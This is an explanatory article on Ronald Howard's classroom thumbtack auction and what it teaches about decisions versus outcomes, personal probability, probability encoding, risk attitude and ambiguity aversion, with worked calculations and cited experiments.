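# Howard's Thumbtack Demonstration: Betting on a Tossed Tack to Teach Probability and the Value of Information

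## What happens in the thumbtack demonstration?

The thumbtack demonstration is a classroom exercise in decision analysis, the discipline of making good decisions when the outcome is uncertain. An instructor auctions off a bet on whether a tossed thumbtack will land pin up or pin down. Before anyone learns the result, the students price the bet, think about the odds, and work out what they would pay to know the result in advance. The exercise fits into a single class and needs only a tack, something to cover it with, and some cash.

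### Howard and decision analysis

The exercise belongs to the teaching tradition of Ronald Howard (1934–2024), who taught decision analysis at Stanford University for some five decades. Howard studied electrical engineering and economics at MIT, invented a way to compute the best standing policy for a long chain of decisions, and moved to Stanford in 1965. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four colleagues and former students, traces the field to an executive seminar for General Electric, where someone asked whether the theory Howard was presenting could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. He later gave the name "decision analysis" to the work of applying the mathematics to problems of that size. Poh's *Introduction* (2024), the opening chapter of Kim-Leng Poh's course notes on decision analysis,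 quotes Howard's definition of a decision as a "commitment to a specific course of action that irrevocably allocates valuable resources".

The definition is stricter than everyday usage. A student who hands over $45 for the tack bet has made a decision, but one who only tells a neighbour that it looks worth $60 has not, because that student has paid nothing and can still reconsider.

An analyst asks what a person can do, what they know and what they want, and then works out which action follows. Howard gave an example in Raha's *A Conversation with Professor Ron Howard* (2013). President Carter had banned the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, and Howard's consulting group had to advise on a reprocessing plant that three companies had built in South Carolina. The best choice depended on the chance that anyone would ever want the plant again. If there was no chance, the owners might as well scrap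 it; if it was certain, they should leave it alone; in between, it made sense to mothball it. Howard remarked that the analysis looked like a problem from class. It was never published because officials objected that a document could not contain a probability that contradicted presidential policy.

Howard's teaching style suited an exercise built on questions. Raha, a former doctoral student, says Howard disliked lecturing and preferred to ask questions until the other person found the answer. Howard stopped grading in 1977 after reading Robert Pirsig's argument in *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that nobody can be both a judge and a coach. On the course page for Stanford's *MS&E 252*, the introductory class, he promises students a way to reach "clarity of action" but not good results, a difference the tack bet illustrates.

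Howard and Abbas (2015) wrote the textbook from this teaching, *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, after decades of university and professional courses. The tack bet probably belongs in its second chapter, "Experiencing a Decision." That would make sense, because readers go through a decision well before they get the vocabulary for it. "Precise Decision Language" is the fourth chapter, "Handling Uncertainty" the sixth, "Risk Attitude" the eleventh and "Basic Information Gathering" the thirteenth. Poh's notes also put the games before nearly all the theory.

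### The exercise step by step

This account follows Poh's version, and Howard may have used different stakes and figures. Poh starts with a coin. A correct call of heads or tails pays $20, and a wrong one pays nothing. Poh then raises the prize to $100 and asks whether the students' prices for the bet have also gone up fivefold. Next, Poh brings out the tack and offers the same two prizes, and the students enter their tack prices in a table next to their coin prices.

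Starting with the coin is useful because nearly everyone accepts that it is fifty-fifty. If one student would pay $9 for the $20 bet and another only $4, they probably differ in how they feel about risk rather than in what they think the odds are. With a tack, they no longer agree about the odds either. Poh heads this part "Exploiting Asymmetry", which suggests that an object that favours one side could be worth more to the caller than a fair coin.

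The instructor shows the tack and describes a bet on a single toss that pays $100 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. Everyone considers the same uncertain deal, meaning one whose payoff depends on something the holder does not yet know. Each student then writes down the most he or she would pay for it, which is the student's *personal indifferent buying price*. Writing the figure down first makes it harder to adjust once other people start calling out theirs.

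Then the students bid in an open auction, so their private opinions become offers they may have to honour. In one of Poh's exercises, the winning bid is $45. The winner pays and owns the deal. Because the payment is irrevocable, the class has now seen a decision in Howard's sense.

The others may now try to buy the deal from its owner, who has to name the lowest price he or she would accept, called the *personal indifferent selling price*. The offers make the owner see that keeping the deal is also a choice. The owner in Poh's exercise paid $45 and settles on a selling price of $75. This is reasonable because the $45 is already spent, so the selling price should depend only on what the deal is worth to the owner from now on.

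At the end of the class, the instructor tosses the tack under a cover, and a classmate looks at it. People tend to confuse uncertain events with future ones, and the cover is meant to show the difference. The tack has already landed, but the owner doesn't know which way.

The classmate offers to tell the owner truthfully how the tack landed before the owner has to call, and Poh asks how much the owner should pay, at most, for this information. This step prices the information separately from the deal. The classmate stands in for the clairvoyant, an imagined person in Howard's teaching who can report any well-defined fact but gives no advice.

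The owner then calls "pin up" or "pin down", relying on an opinion about the tack if they have not bought the answer. The cover comes off, the instructor pays $100 or nothing, and the class can compare the outcome with the earlier decisions.

By then, people in the room have faced several such decisions: how high to bid, whether to sell, whether to buy the answer, and how to call the toss. Most of them will have been thinking of it all as one bet.

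### A good call can lose

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the tack landed pin up, declines to pay to find out, and calls pin up. The cover comes off, the tack is lying pin down, and the owner loses the $45. The loss doesn't show that the owner called badly or that a neighbour who muttered "pin down" had better judgement.

Poh asks students to distinguish a decision from its outcome. Because of luck, both good and careless decisions can turn out well or badly, so students should judge the call by what the owner knew when making it. An owner who thinks pin up is 70 percent likely expects to win seven times in ten by calling pin up and three times in ten by calling pin down. Seeing afterwards that the tack landed pin down changes neither number, because the owner did not know the result when making the call. If the neighbour had no reason for saying "pin down", they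 were lucky.

The owner can make one decision in the exercise well and another badly. If the classmate had asked only $1 for the answer, an owner who was 70 percent sure would have blundered by refusing, because the dollar would have removed a 30 percent chance of missing out on $100. Refusing would have been a blunder even if the tack had landed pin up and the owner had collected. The call itself was sound however the tack landed, given what the owner knew after refusing.

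In one exercise, Poh asks which of four things a good decision will bring about: clarity of action, a minimised risk of poor outcomes, a good outcome, or knowledge of what will happen. The last two are easy to reject. The tack bet shows why the second, though more tempting, is also wrong. Anyone who wanted to minimise the risk of a poor outcome would have stayed out of the auction. The winner risked losing $45 because the prize seemed to justify it, and for someone who valued the deal at $75, that was a good decision. That leaves clarity of action, which is the aim in Howard's message to students.

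Judging a decision separately from its outcome does not excuse every loser. An owner who never looked at the tack, or who called pin down while believing pin up more likely, decided badly however the tack landed. Outcomes also count as evidence once there are enough of them. One lost call at 70 percent means very little, but a person who loses sixty out of a hundred such calls should doubt how they arrive at 70 percent.

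A more serious problem is that Poh defines a good decision as one "made properly with a decision analysis process". This judges decisions by the field's own method, so someone who doesn't already accept the method has no reason to agree. In the classroom, it is enough to require that the call fit the owner's beliefs, preferences and available options. Most students would accept this weaker standard before hearing any theory.

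John Denker's account of a similar bet shows that a bet can be a good decision even if the bettor cannot predict the outcome. In *applications of game theory* (2014), a message to a forum for physics educators, Denker describes paying $10 in a class for a chance to win $25 by calling the toss of an upholstery tack. Denker chose the call by flipping a coin. When a reader wondered how a coin could predict a tack, Denker replied that it did not need to. A random call is right half the time however the tack is weighted, so the bet was worth $12.50 on average, more than the $10 paid. Calling at random also protected Denker from a tosser who might know the tack better or steer a player's guess. The man running the game confirmed afterwards that the tacks landed each way about equally often. Denker does not say whether the call was right, but the answer would not change whether the decision was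 good. A player with a real opinion about the tack, and no reason to distrust the tosser, would do better to use that opinion than the coin.

### Who else has taught it, and what students learn

Denker does not name the instructor or the course, so the story is evidence only that somebody besides Poh has run a tack bet in class. David Heckerman, one of Howard's students, also uses the tack, but without any betting. In *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (1996), he uses a tossed thumbtack to explain what it means to have a degree of belief and how observations should change it, and credits the example to a paper Howard published in 1970. He was still using the tack in *Heckerthoughts* (2023). The abstract of Howard's 1970 paper, *Decision analysis*, mentions a coin-tossing example but no tack, so it is hard to say when the tack or the auction became part of the teaching.

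The lesson about outcomes has spread more widely than the bet itself. Howard was the first president of the Decision Education Foundation, which formed in 2001 to bring decision analysis to young people. Its course page, *LEARN decision skills*, teaches that whether a decision is good depends on how you make it.

Whether the tack bet teaches any of this better than an ordinary lecture is an open question, as no study measuring what students learn from it has turned up. The available evidence is testimonials about whole courses and programmes. In Incidental Insights' *Ronald A. Howard, RIP*, a former student recalls Howard's introductory class as one of the few "step-function jumps" in a whole education, and graduates praise the same course on Stanford's page for him. In Decision Education Foundation's *Generate Decision Power*, teachers report that their students gained confidence in their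 own abilities. These are the views of people who liked the course or taught the programme, published on pages meant to honour or promote it, and they concern months of teaching rather than an exercise that takes up part of one class. A fair test would give one group the auction and another the same ideas on a blackboard, then ask both some weeks later to judge a sensible decision that had turned out badly.

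## What is the probability of pin up, and whose probability is it?

The owner of the deal was 70 percent sure of pin up. Before the class can ask where such a number comes from, it has to define the event, because "the tack lands pin up" is more open to dispute than one might expect.

### Defining the event

A flat-headed thumbtack normally lands either on its head with the pin in the air or tipped over with the point and the edge of the head touching the table. Heckerman calls the first position tails and the second heads, but a newcomer could easily reverse them, so "pin up" and "pin down" are clearer names. If the tack leans against a wall, or rolls off the table and lands pin up on the carpet, two honest people could disagree about who won the $100.

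Decision analysts check whether an event is clearly defined by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the past and the future. The event passes the *clarity test* if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking any questions. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) give the example of "the price of wheat in 1980", which fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on which day, at which exchange, and whether the buying or the selling price was meant. The test is passed by the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago exchange on June 30, 1980.

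A version of the tack bet that passes might have the instructor toss this tack onto this table. "Pin up" means that the tack comes to rest with its head flat on the tabletop, and any other resting position on the tabletop counts as "pin down". If the tack leaves the table or ends up touching anything else, the instructor tosses again. The wording includes the table because a tack may bounce differently on felt than on wood. It doesn't require a "fair" toss because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as fair.

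### The probability belongs to a person

Howard held that the probability of pin up depends on what the person assigning it knows, and is not a physical property of the tack like its weight. OR/MS Today traces his view to the physicist Edwin Jaynes and, through Jaynes, to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Myron Tribus, then dean of engineering at Dartmouth, gave Howard a manuscript in which Jaynes attached to every probability a symbol for the information of the person assigning it. Howard adopted this practice and used an ampersand for the person's *state of information*, meaning everything the person knows at the time. P(pin up | &) is then the probability of pin up for someone who knows &, and there is no probability of pin up without an &.

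Suppose the tack has been tossed and covered. A classmate who looked under the cover saw it pin up and assigns a probability of 1. The owner says 0.7, and another student, who distrusts top-heavy objects, says 0.4. In Howard's view, all three can be right because they know different things. If probability were a property of the tack, at least two of them would be wrong. Removing the cover doesn't move the tack, but it raises the owner's probability from 0.7 to 1.

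Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own ignorance for a fact about nature. Someone who believes that the tack under the cover is itself undecided, 70 percent one way and 30 percent the other, has committed it. Stael von Holstein and Matheson define information as whatever causes a person to change a probability. By that definition, being told that the tack is pin up is information for the owner but not for the classmate.

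A personal probability still has to follow the ordinary rules of probability. Heckerman gives an argument for this that goes back to the physicist Richard Cox. It starts from three requirements: a person can express a degree of belief as a single number; the belief that two things are both true depends only on the belief in the second and the belief in the first given the second; and the belief that something is false depends only on the belief that it is true. Together with some mild technical conditions, these requirements imply the rules of probability, so an owner who assigns 0.7 to pin up must assign 0.3 to pin down.

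However, the argument gives no reason to prefer a probability of 0.7 to one of 0.4. Some people also dispute the first requirement, because they feel that one number cannot capture the difference between a coin they understand and a tack they don't.

### Finding the number with a wheel

Few students can arrive at a probability such as 0.7 by introspection alone. Howard's colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed methods to help people do this. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the process as extracting and quantifying individual judgement. The group's favourite tool was the *probability wheel*, a disc with a blue and an orange sector whose sizes the interviewer can change, and a fixed pointer to show where the disc stops.

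For the tack, the interviewer offers a choice of two deals. One pays $100 if the tack lands pin up. The other pays $100 if the wheel stops with the pointer on orange. Suppose the wheel starts half orange and the student prefers the tack. The interviewer enlarges the orange sector to 80 percent, and now the student prefers the wheel. At 70 percent the student no longer cares which deal to take, so the student's probability of pin up is 0.7. (The classroom deal is worth more than this one to anybody who leans towards pin down, because its holder can choose the call.)

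The student's feelings about risk drop out because both deals have the same prizes. Write u(100) for how much the student values having the $100 and u(0) for how much they value getting nothing. With probability p of pin up and an orange share of w, the student compares

p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0)

with

w × u(100) + (1 − w) × u(0).

The difference is (p − w) × (u(100) − u(0)). As long as the student would rather have $100 than nothing, its sign depends only on whether p is larger than w. Students who assign the same probability to pin up will therefore settle on the same wheel setting, whatever their attitude to risk. The price a student put on the deal would reflect both that probability and the student's attitude to risk. The wheel method works only if the student has nothing against the tack merely because its odds are unknown.

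The manual also gives practical reasons for using the wheel. When an event can go only two ways, people tend to start at fifty-fifty and move too little from there. To counter this, the manual suggests having the person think up a story for each result while the wheel shows both chances side by side. In one sample interview, a man forecasting sales of a new product first gives one chance in ten that they will exceed 3,000 units. Later, using the wheel, he gives only about a 5 percent chance that they will exceed 2,500. This contradicts his first answer, which he withdraws. The wheel works less well for probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, because people struggle to compare thin slices.

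An interviewer asking about a quantity such as sales can fix a sales figure and ask for its probability, or fix a probability on the wheel and ask for the matching figure. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports that the first method was slightly more accurate and slightly faster, and that most participants preferred it. This is mildly encouraging for the tack, where the event is fixed from the start, though the participants were judging continuous quantities. No method gives a very precise probability. As Heckerman points out, hardly anyone can say that their probability is 0.601 and not 0.599, and most decisions would be the same with either number.

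### Learning from practice tosses

If the instructor now tosses the tack ten times in full view and it lands pin up seven times, how much should a student change their probability of pin up on the next toss?

Heckerman works through this problem using the *long-run fraction*, the share of pin-up landings in a very long series of tosses of the same tack. Call it f. Nobody in the room knows f, but a student can spread belief over its possible values, and one with no idea at all might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each pin up then multiplies the weight on a value f by f, and each pin down multiplies it by 1 − f. After k pin-ups in n tosses the weight is proportional to f^k × (1 − f)^(n−k). The probability that the next toss lands pin up is the average of f under these weights, which comes to

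(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Seven pin-ups in ten tosses give a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. This is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the uniform prior has the same effect as two earlier tosses, one pin up and one pin down. With no tosses, the formula gives one half.

Howard gives the reason for taking an average in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988). He imagined a "definitive" number that a person would adopt as the probability on learning it. For the tack, that number is f. To be consistent, someone who doesn't know f must assign its mean as the probability of pin up on a single toss.

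Seeing one pin up raises the probability of another by the variance of f divided by its mean. For the even spread, the variance is 1/12 and the mean is 1/2, so the probability rises by 1/6, from 0.5 to 0.667. It stays the same only if the person is certain of f, which makes the variance zero. Howard concluded that unless a person is absolutely sure a coin is fair, seeing a head must make another head more likely. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear power plants, where the failure of one can sharply raise the probability that another in the same group will fail.

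Heckerman also imagines a tack that may have come from a magic shop. The student gives a 40 percent chance that it is heavily weighted one way, 40 percent the other way, and 20 percent that it is normal. The last row below shows the averages calculated from Heckerman's figures for these three possibilities.

| What the person believes | Before any toss | After one pin up (or head) | After seven in ten |
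|---|---|---|---|
| A coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A tack, every f equally likely | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A tack that may be a trick | 0.5 | 0.851 | 0.707 |

All three people would set the wheel at one half before the first toss but disagree after it. The person with the possible trick tack would change their probability a great deal after one landing, then move it back as mixed results made a trick less likely. The person with the coin would learn nothing from any toss. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* shows how strict the fair-coin assumption is, since the probability stays at 0.5 even after a thousand heads in a row. Its author adds that hardly anyone would still hold to the assumption by then, so what people call knowing that a coin is fair must usually be something weaker.

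An interviewer can measure how firmly someone holds an opinion by asking about tosses that haven't happened. A student might put the probability of pin up at 0.6, then move to 0.65 when asked to imagine seeing one pin up. If the student's beliefs have the convenient mathematical form that Heckerman uses, these two answers mean that the opinion carries as much weight as seven earlier tosses, 4.2 of them pin up. Seven pin-ups in ten real tosses would then bring the student to 11.2/17, or 0.659. Diaconis (2003) reports that fifty tosses are often enough for the observed share of pin-ups to swamp the starting opinion, though a very firm opinion may take many more tosses to outweigh.

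### Real tacks and the long-run fraction

*Tack Tossing* (Denker, 2015) describes a classroom experiment with real upholstery tacks. Each student shakes five tacks in a small box, counts how many land in the position Denker calls heads, and repeats this for fifty batches, or 250 tosses. In Denker's own data, the share of heads was 40 percent after the first batch, 53.3 percent after the third, and 46.7 percent after the ninth, with 21 heads in 45 tosses. Starting from the even spread, the formula then gives a probability of 22/47, or 0.468, that the next toss lands heads.

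With forty-five tosses, the uncertainty is about seven percentage points either way, so the two outcomes might well be equally likely for these tacks. With the full 250, it would be about three points. Denker says that students are always amazed at how slowly the average settles, and that the chance of heads, though not exactly one half, may be closer to it than the tack's lopsided shape suggests. The figure should not be applied to thumbtacks, which have a different shape.

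Denker likes the exercise because "nobody knows the probability of heads until they do the experiment." Howard would not have put it that way, because each student has a probability before the first shake of the box and only the long-run fraction of heads is unknown.

A frequentist, someone who uses the word "probability" only for long-run fractions, would agree with Denker's wording. The fraction depends on the shape of the tack, how people toss it and what it lands on, and people's opinions don't change it. On this view, what Howard calls a probability is only a report of how confident someone feels. The frequentist can add that a student who says 0.9 about a tack that lands pin up 47 percent of the time has made a mistake, regardless of what the student knew.

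Jaynes replied that people nearly always need an answer about the individual case. In one of his examples, the standard calculation gives a 0.46 chance of eight or more successes in ten trials, but eight is out of reach once the first six trials have produced only three. A frequentist can handle this fairly easily by considering only the series that begin with three successes in six trials, none of which reaches eight. The covered tack is harder. A frequentist can say that always calling pin up would win a fraction f of the time, but the owner must make a single call now without knowing f.

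The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to keep both ideas. Suppose a student considers any two sequences of tosses equally likely if they have the same length and the same number of pin-ups, however long they are. Up-up-down, up-down-up and down-up-up would be equally likely, for example. The order of the tosses then tells the student nothing, and the student's beliefs are called *exchangeable*. De Finetti proved that such a student will assign the same probabilities as someone who thinks that the tack has a fixed but unknown long-run fraction of pin-ups and that, given this fraction, the tosses are independent. The student can therefore be described as unsure about the long-run fraction, which is the frequentist's probability. Heckerman concludes that there is no need to choose between the two camps.

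That seems right for the tack, but it depends on the student believing that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. If the pin bends a little with each landing, or the instructor's wrist tires, later tosses are better evidence about the next one than earlier tosses are. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) describes three people who watch a coin give five heads and then three tails. One of them suspects that each flip depends on the flip before, and puts the chance of another head at only 0.325, whereas the even-spread formula, which ignores order, would give 0.6. The three end up with very different probabilities, but according to the paper, none of them can be called incorrect.

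### Consistent but badly calibrated

We can still find fault with someone's probabilities if we have many of them. If a person is well *calibrated*, about one in five of the events they gave a probability of 0.2 should happen. Stael von Holstein and Matheson draw what they call a typical curve, on which events given 0.2 happen about 35 percent of the time. Someone who gives 0.2 to pin up and 0.8 to pin down breaks no rule of probability but may still be far too sure.

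Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A student who chose every call by flipping a coin, as Denker did, and always gave it a 0.5 probability of being right would be well calibrated without knowing anything about tacks.

An analyst who knows that events someone rates at 0.2 happen 35 percent of the time could replace each 0.2 with 0.35. The manual advises training instead, partly because people object when others change their judgements. The trainer asks people questions with known answers, such as how much whiskey the United States legally produced in 1970, and shows them how often they were right. A class that tosses its tack once for money gets far too little of this feedback to learn whether events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

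## What is the bet worth before the tack is tossed?

A student's price for the deal depends on their attitude to risk as well as the probability they assign to the tack landing pin up. Their bid may differ from both of the prices that decision analysts care about.

### Buying and selling prices

A perfectly consistent person's buying price can differ from their selling price, also called the *certain equivalent*, because owning the deal makes them richer. A student who has only $100, values every doubling of wealth equally, and has a 0.6 chance of calling the toss correctly would pay at most $47.10 for the deal. If given the deal for free, the same student would want at least $51.57 to sell it. For a student with a few thousand dollars, the two prices would be almost identical.

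The money already spent at the auction affects the selling price only by leaving the owner a little poorer. Suppose a student gets carried away and pays $55, then decides the deal is worth $48 to them. If a classmate offers $50, the student should sell, because $50 is more than the deal is worth to them. Many people would refuse, though, because selling means accepting a $5 loss.

### What a bid reveals

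Suppose John wins the auction with a bid of $46. If he bid sensibly, his buying price is at least $46, but it could be much higher. In an open auction he may have stopped at $46 only because the last rival dropped out at $45.

When bids are sealed and the winner pays their own bid, there is a reason to bid low, because a winner who bids their full buying price pays exactly what the deal is worth to them and gains nothing. Kellogg School of Management's *DECS 452 Week 1 Supplement* gives results from class auctions of this kind between 1989 and 2016. A $25 bid won about 31 percent of the time and a $50 bid about 61 percent. A risk-neutral bidder who valued the prize at $60 would have gained about $10.80 on average by bidding $25 (a 31 percent chance of a $35 profit), but only about $6 by bidding $50. More rivals would leave less room for bidding low.

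Experimenters have the same difficulty. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that asked people for the most they would stake on draws from various urns. Higher stakes gave a better chance of playing, but players paid whatever they had staked, so the researchers treat the stakes only as a rough guide to what people would pay. The usual remedy is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the student names a price, the instructor draws another at random, and the student buys at the random price if it is no higher than the one they named. The student then risks missing a bargain by naming too low a price, or overpaying by naming one that is too high.

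In *The gambler*, Lawrence Krakauer (2011) recalls an auction in an MIT course on statistical decision theory in about 1966. The instructor passed a quarter around the room and asked what students would pay for a toss that won $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Most wrote $50 or slightly less, with many at $48 or $49. The instructor doubted that poor graduate students would risk so much, so he collected $2 from most of them to fund the prize and asked for new bids, this time for real money.

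Most bids dropped substantially, and some students bid just $1. Krakauer bid about $39 or $40, knowing that a friend had won the year before with about $38. The winning bid was $55. The winner wrote a cheque, flipped the coin and lost, and the class voted to spend the money on a party.

The lower bids may show that people are more careful with real money, as the instructor suspected. But the second round was also the first in which the winner would pay their own bid, so some of the drop may have been tactical. The $55 is easier to interpret because nobody gains by bidding above their buying price. The winner presumably either liked the gamble or made a mistake.

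Krakauer later heard that a group of General Electric middle managers had played the same game with a winning bid of only around $16. He took this as a measure of how little risk they would accept. But the story is second-hand, and the managers may have been willing to pay more than they bid. Krakauer doesn't name the MIT instructor, and Howard had probably left for Stanford by then, so there is no good reason to credit Howard with the class.

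### Putting a number on risk

A *risk-neutral* owner values a deal at its average payoff. With a 0.6 chance of a correct call, the $100 deal is worth 0.6 × $100, or $60. A *risk-averse* owner would sell for less than the average, and a *risk-seeking* owner would demand more. An owner who is 70 percent sure of the call but refuses anything below $75 is therefore risk-seeking, at least for this bet.

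To calculate a risk-averse owner's price, analysts use a curve that shows how much each sum of money is worth to that person. A common choice is the exponential curve, for example

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100),

where x is in dollars. The curve flattens as x grows, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. It gives u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 0.632, which makes the average value of the deal 0.6 × 0.632, or 0.379. The certain equivalent c is the sum of cash with the same value:

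1 − exp(−c/100) = 0.379, so c = −100 × ln(0.621) = $47.69.

This owner would give up $12.31 of the average payoff to avoid the risk. With an exponential curve, a person's wealth doesn't affect their prices, so $47.69 is also the buying price. The 100 in the formula is the owner's *risk tolerance*, and a larger number would mean an owner more willing to take risks. Someone with a risk tolerance of $100 would barely be willing to accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $49.

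| Chance of a correct call | $100 deal, risk-neutral | $100 deal, risk-averse | $20 deal, risk-neutral | $20 deal, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | $50 | $37.99 | $10 | $9.50 |
| 0.6 | $60 | $47.69 | $12 | $11.51 |
| 0.7 | $70 | $58.43 | $14 | $13.57 |

The table shows why students' prices need not rise fivefold when the prize does. With a 0.6 chance of winning, the risk-averse owner values the $20 deal at $11.51, nearly its average payoff. Five times $11.51 is $57.55, but the same owner values the $100 deal at only $47.69.

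This curve is unsuitable for much larger sums. With a 0.6 chance of winning, the price never exceeds $91.63, even for a prize of a million dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a curve that fits someone's classroom bets may be of little use in predicting how they would choose a mortgage.

The analyst has to draw a curve that suits larger stakes. Howard Raiffa's course notes, *Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*, give the example of an oil prospector, Mr. Chelsea. He faces a 50 percent chance of losing $50,000, a 20 percent chance of losing $10,000, a 20 percent chance of gaining $100,000 and a 10 percent chance of gaining $200,000. The venture makes $13,000 on average, but on Chelsea's curve it is as bad as a certain loss of $17,000, so he would pay up to that much to get out of it.

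### Why the tack should be worth at least as much as the coin

If p is the student's probability of pin up, calling pin up wins the $100 with probability p and calling pin down wins it with probability 1 − p. The student can choose the better call, so the chance of winning is the larger of the two, which is never below the one-half chance of winning the same prize on a fair coin. A student who gives pin up only a 0.2 chance has a better bet than the coin, because they can call pin down and have a 0.8 chance of winning.

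A student who has no idea what p is can do as John Denker did and flip a fair coin, calling pin up on heads and pin down on tails. The probability of a correct call is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. In *applications of game theory*, Denker adds that the man tossing the tack had a matching precaution available, which was to trim it until it landed each way about half the time. Then no physicist could gain an edge by studying its shape. Denker also warns that a coin toss isn't necessarily random if the person tossing it doesn't want it to be.

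A student who would pay $40 for the coin deal but only $30 for the tack deal is willing to pay $10 extra for known odds, even though they could make the tack deal an even bet by flipping a coin to choose their call. This is *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for a bet with known odds over an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds.

The argument fails if the deal pays only on pin up. The chance of winning is then p, which may well be below one half, and flipping a coin doesn't help because there is no call to make. A risk-neutral student who gives pin up a 0.3 chance should pay $30 for this deal and $50 for the coin, even with no aversion to ambiguity.

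To detect ambiguity aversion here, the instructor would also have to ask for the price of a deal that pays only if the tack lands pin down. If the student prices both deals below the same bet on a coin, no value of p can explain both prices, since p and 1 − p cannot both be less than one half.

### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern using two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between red and black in either urn, but for each color they preferred to bet on the urn with the known ratio. He asked them informally rather than in a controlled experiment.

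These answers conflict with the axioms of the statistician L. J. Savage, which imply that a rational person acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Ellsberg's main point was that many thoughtful people stood by their choices after he showed them the conflict. He reported that Savage was one of them.

Ellsberg fixed the colour of each bet in advance, so his subjects were like someone whose deal pays only on pin up. He said so in a footnote, adding that people who could choose the colour might flip a coin and that this might change their choices. Raiffa had been letting his students choose. In *An experiment involving objective and subjective uncertainties*, a memorandum for his seminar, students name a colour and then state the most they would pay to draw from each urn, which is the thumbtack deal with urns in place of the tack.

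Raiffa used the coin flip in his published reply to Ellsberg in 1961. Someone who lets a fair coin pick the colour has an even chance of winning with the unknown urn, so they have no reason to pay more for the known one.

In another of Raiffa's memoranda, from January 1958, the players get ten draws and choose an urn each time. In a repeated game, the unknown urn can be better because the player can learn from it. The same is true of the tack, since a student who starts with no idea of the long-run fraction can call whichever side came up first and win the second toss with probability 2/3.

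### Can ambiguity aversion be reasonable?

Ellsberg thought people were responding to how much they trusted their information, as well as to the payoffs and probabilities. Someone may judge red and black equally likely and still wonder, "How much do I really know about the problem?" This seems a fair description of how people feel about the tack, but it doesn't answer Raiffa's argument, because a student who flips a coin doesn't need to know anything about the tack.

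A better reply is that after the flip the student still holds a bet at unknown odds, on pin up if the coin lands heads and on pin down if it lands tails. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) similarly argues that a coin flipped before the ball is drawn offers no protection against ambiguity. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, add a problem of commitment. An ambiguity-averse person who dislikes the resulting bet may want to flip again, and may eventually give up and take the known odds.

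Raiffa's argument is the stronger one when the student can commit to the coin. However much the unknown odds lower the chance of winning a bet on pin up, they raise the chance of winning a bet on pin down by the same amount, and the coin is equally likely to choose either bet. The classroom exercise also suits his argument, because the tack is already lying under its cover when the owner calls. The owner can ask a classmate to flip the coin and announce the call, so the owner can't change it after seeing the coin.

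People may also avoid unknown odds because they are suspicious. The person who filled the urn knows more about it than the bettor, and avoiding bets against better-informed people is often wise. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Daniel Chen removed this difference in knowledge while keeping the odds unknown, and found that subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. A student who worries about what the instructor knows about the tack can again use a coin, as Denker did.

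### Do people use the coin?

Many people don't flip a coin to choose their side of a bet, even when they could. Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, ran a test very close to the thumbtack deal. Students in Japan first picked red or black. They then chose between betting on that colour from a box with an unknown mix of red and black balls and betting on green from a box with 9 green balls out of 20. Flipping a coin to pick the colour would have given them a 50 percent chance of winning the first bet, but 50 of the 113 participants chose green, with its 45 percent chance.

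An experimenter can also build the randomising into the payment. Participants choose between known and unknown odds twice, once for each colour, and a die decides which choice counts. Anyone who picks the unknown odds both times has an even chance of winning. In an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues, this cut the share of strictly ambiguity-averse participants from 50 percent to between 25 and 29 percent. Aoyama and Hanaki repeated the experiment and found no significant change. The share was 35.5 percent without the die and 40.5 or 45.5 percent with it, depending on when it was rolled.

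Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people would use the coin if somebody explained it. Subjects could bet on white, with a known 49 percent chance of winning, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mix. Some could also have a third party flip a coin after the draw to pick green or yellow, which gave a 50 percent chance of winning. Of these, 37 percent bet on white and only 26 percent chose the coin. Another group first watched two short videos arguing for and against the coin. In that group, 23 percent bet on white and 55 percent chose the coin.

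The videos contained no new facts about the payoffs, so the researchers concluded that many people had not fully understood the choice. Some apparent ambiguity aversion is probably confusion. But when subjects had no coin option and had to imagine the flip, 58 percent of those who saw both videos bet on white, compared with 45 percent of those who saw neither. That difference could be due to chance, and it isn't evidence that an imaginary coin reassures people as much as a real one.

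Calford (2026), in *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom*, found a strong preference for randomising, including many choices that gave up plainly better prospects. The results didn't fit Raiffa's account, standard expected utility theory, or newer theories in which the timing of the flip matters. A student who flips a coin before calling the tack may therefore be doing so because they like to randomise.

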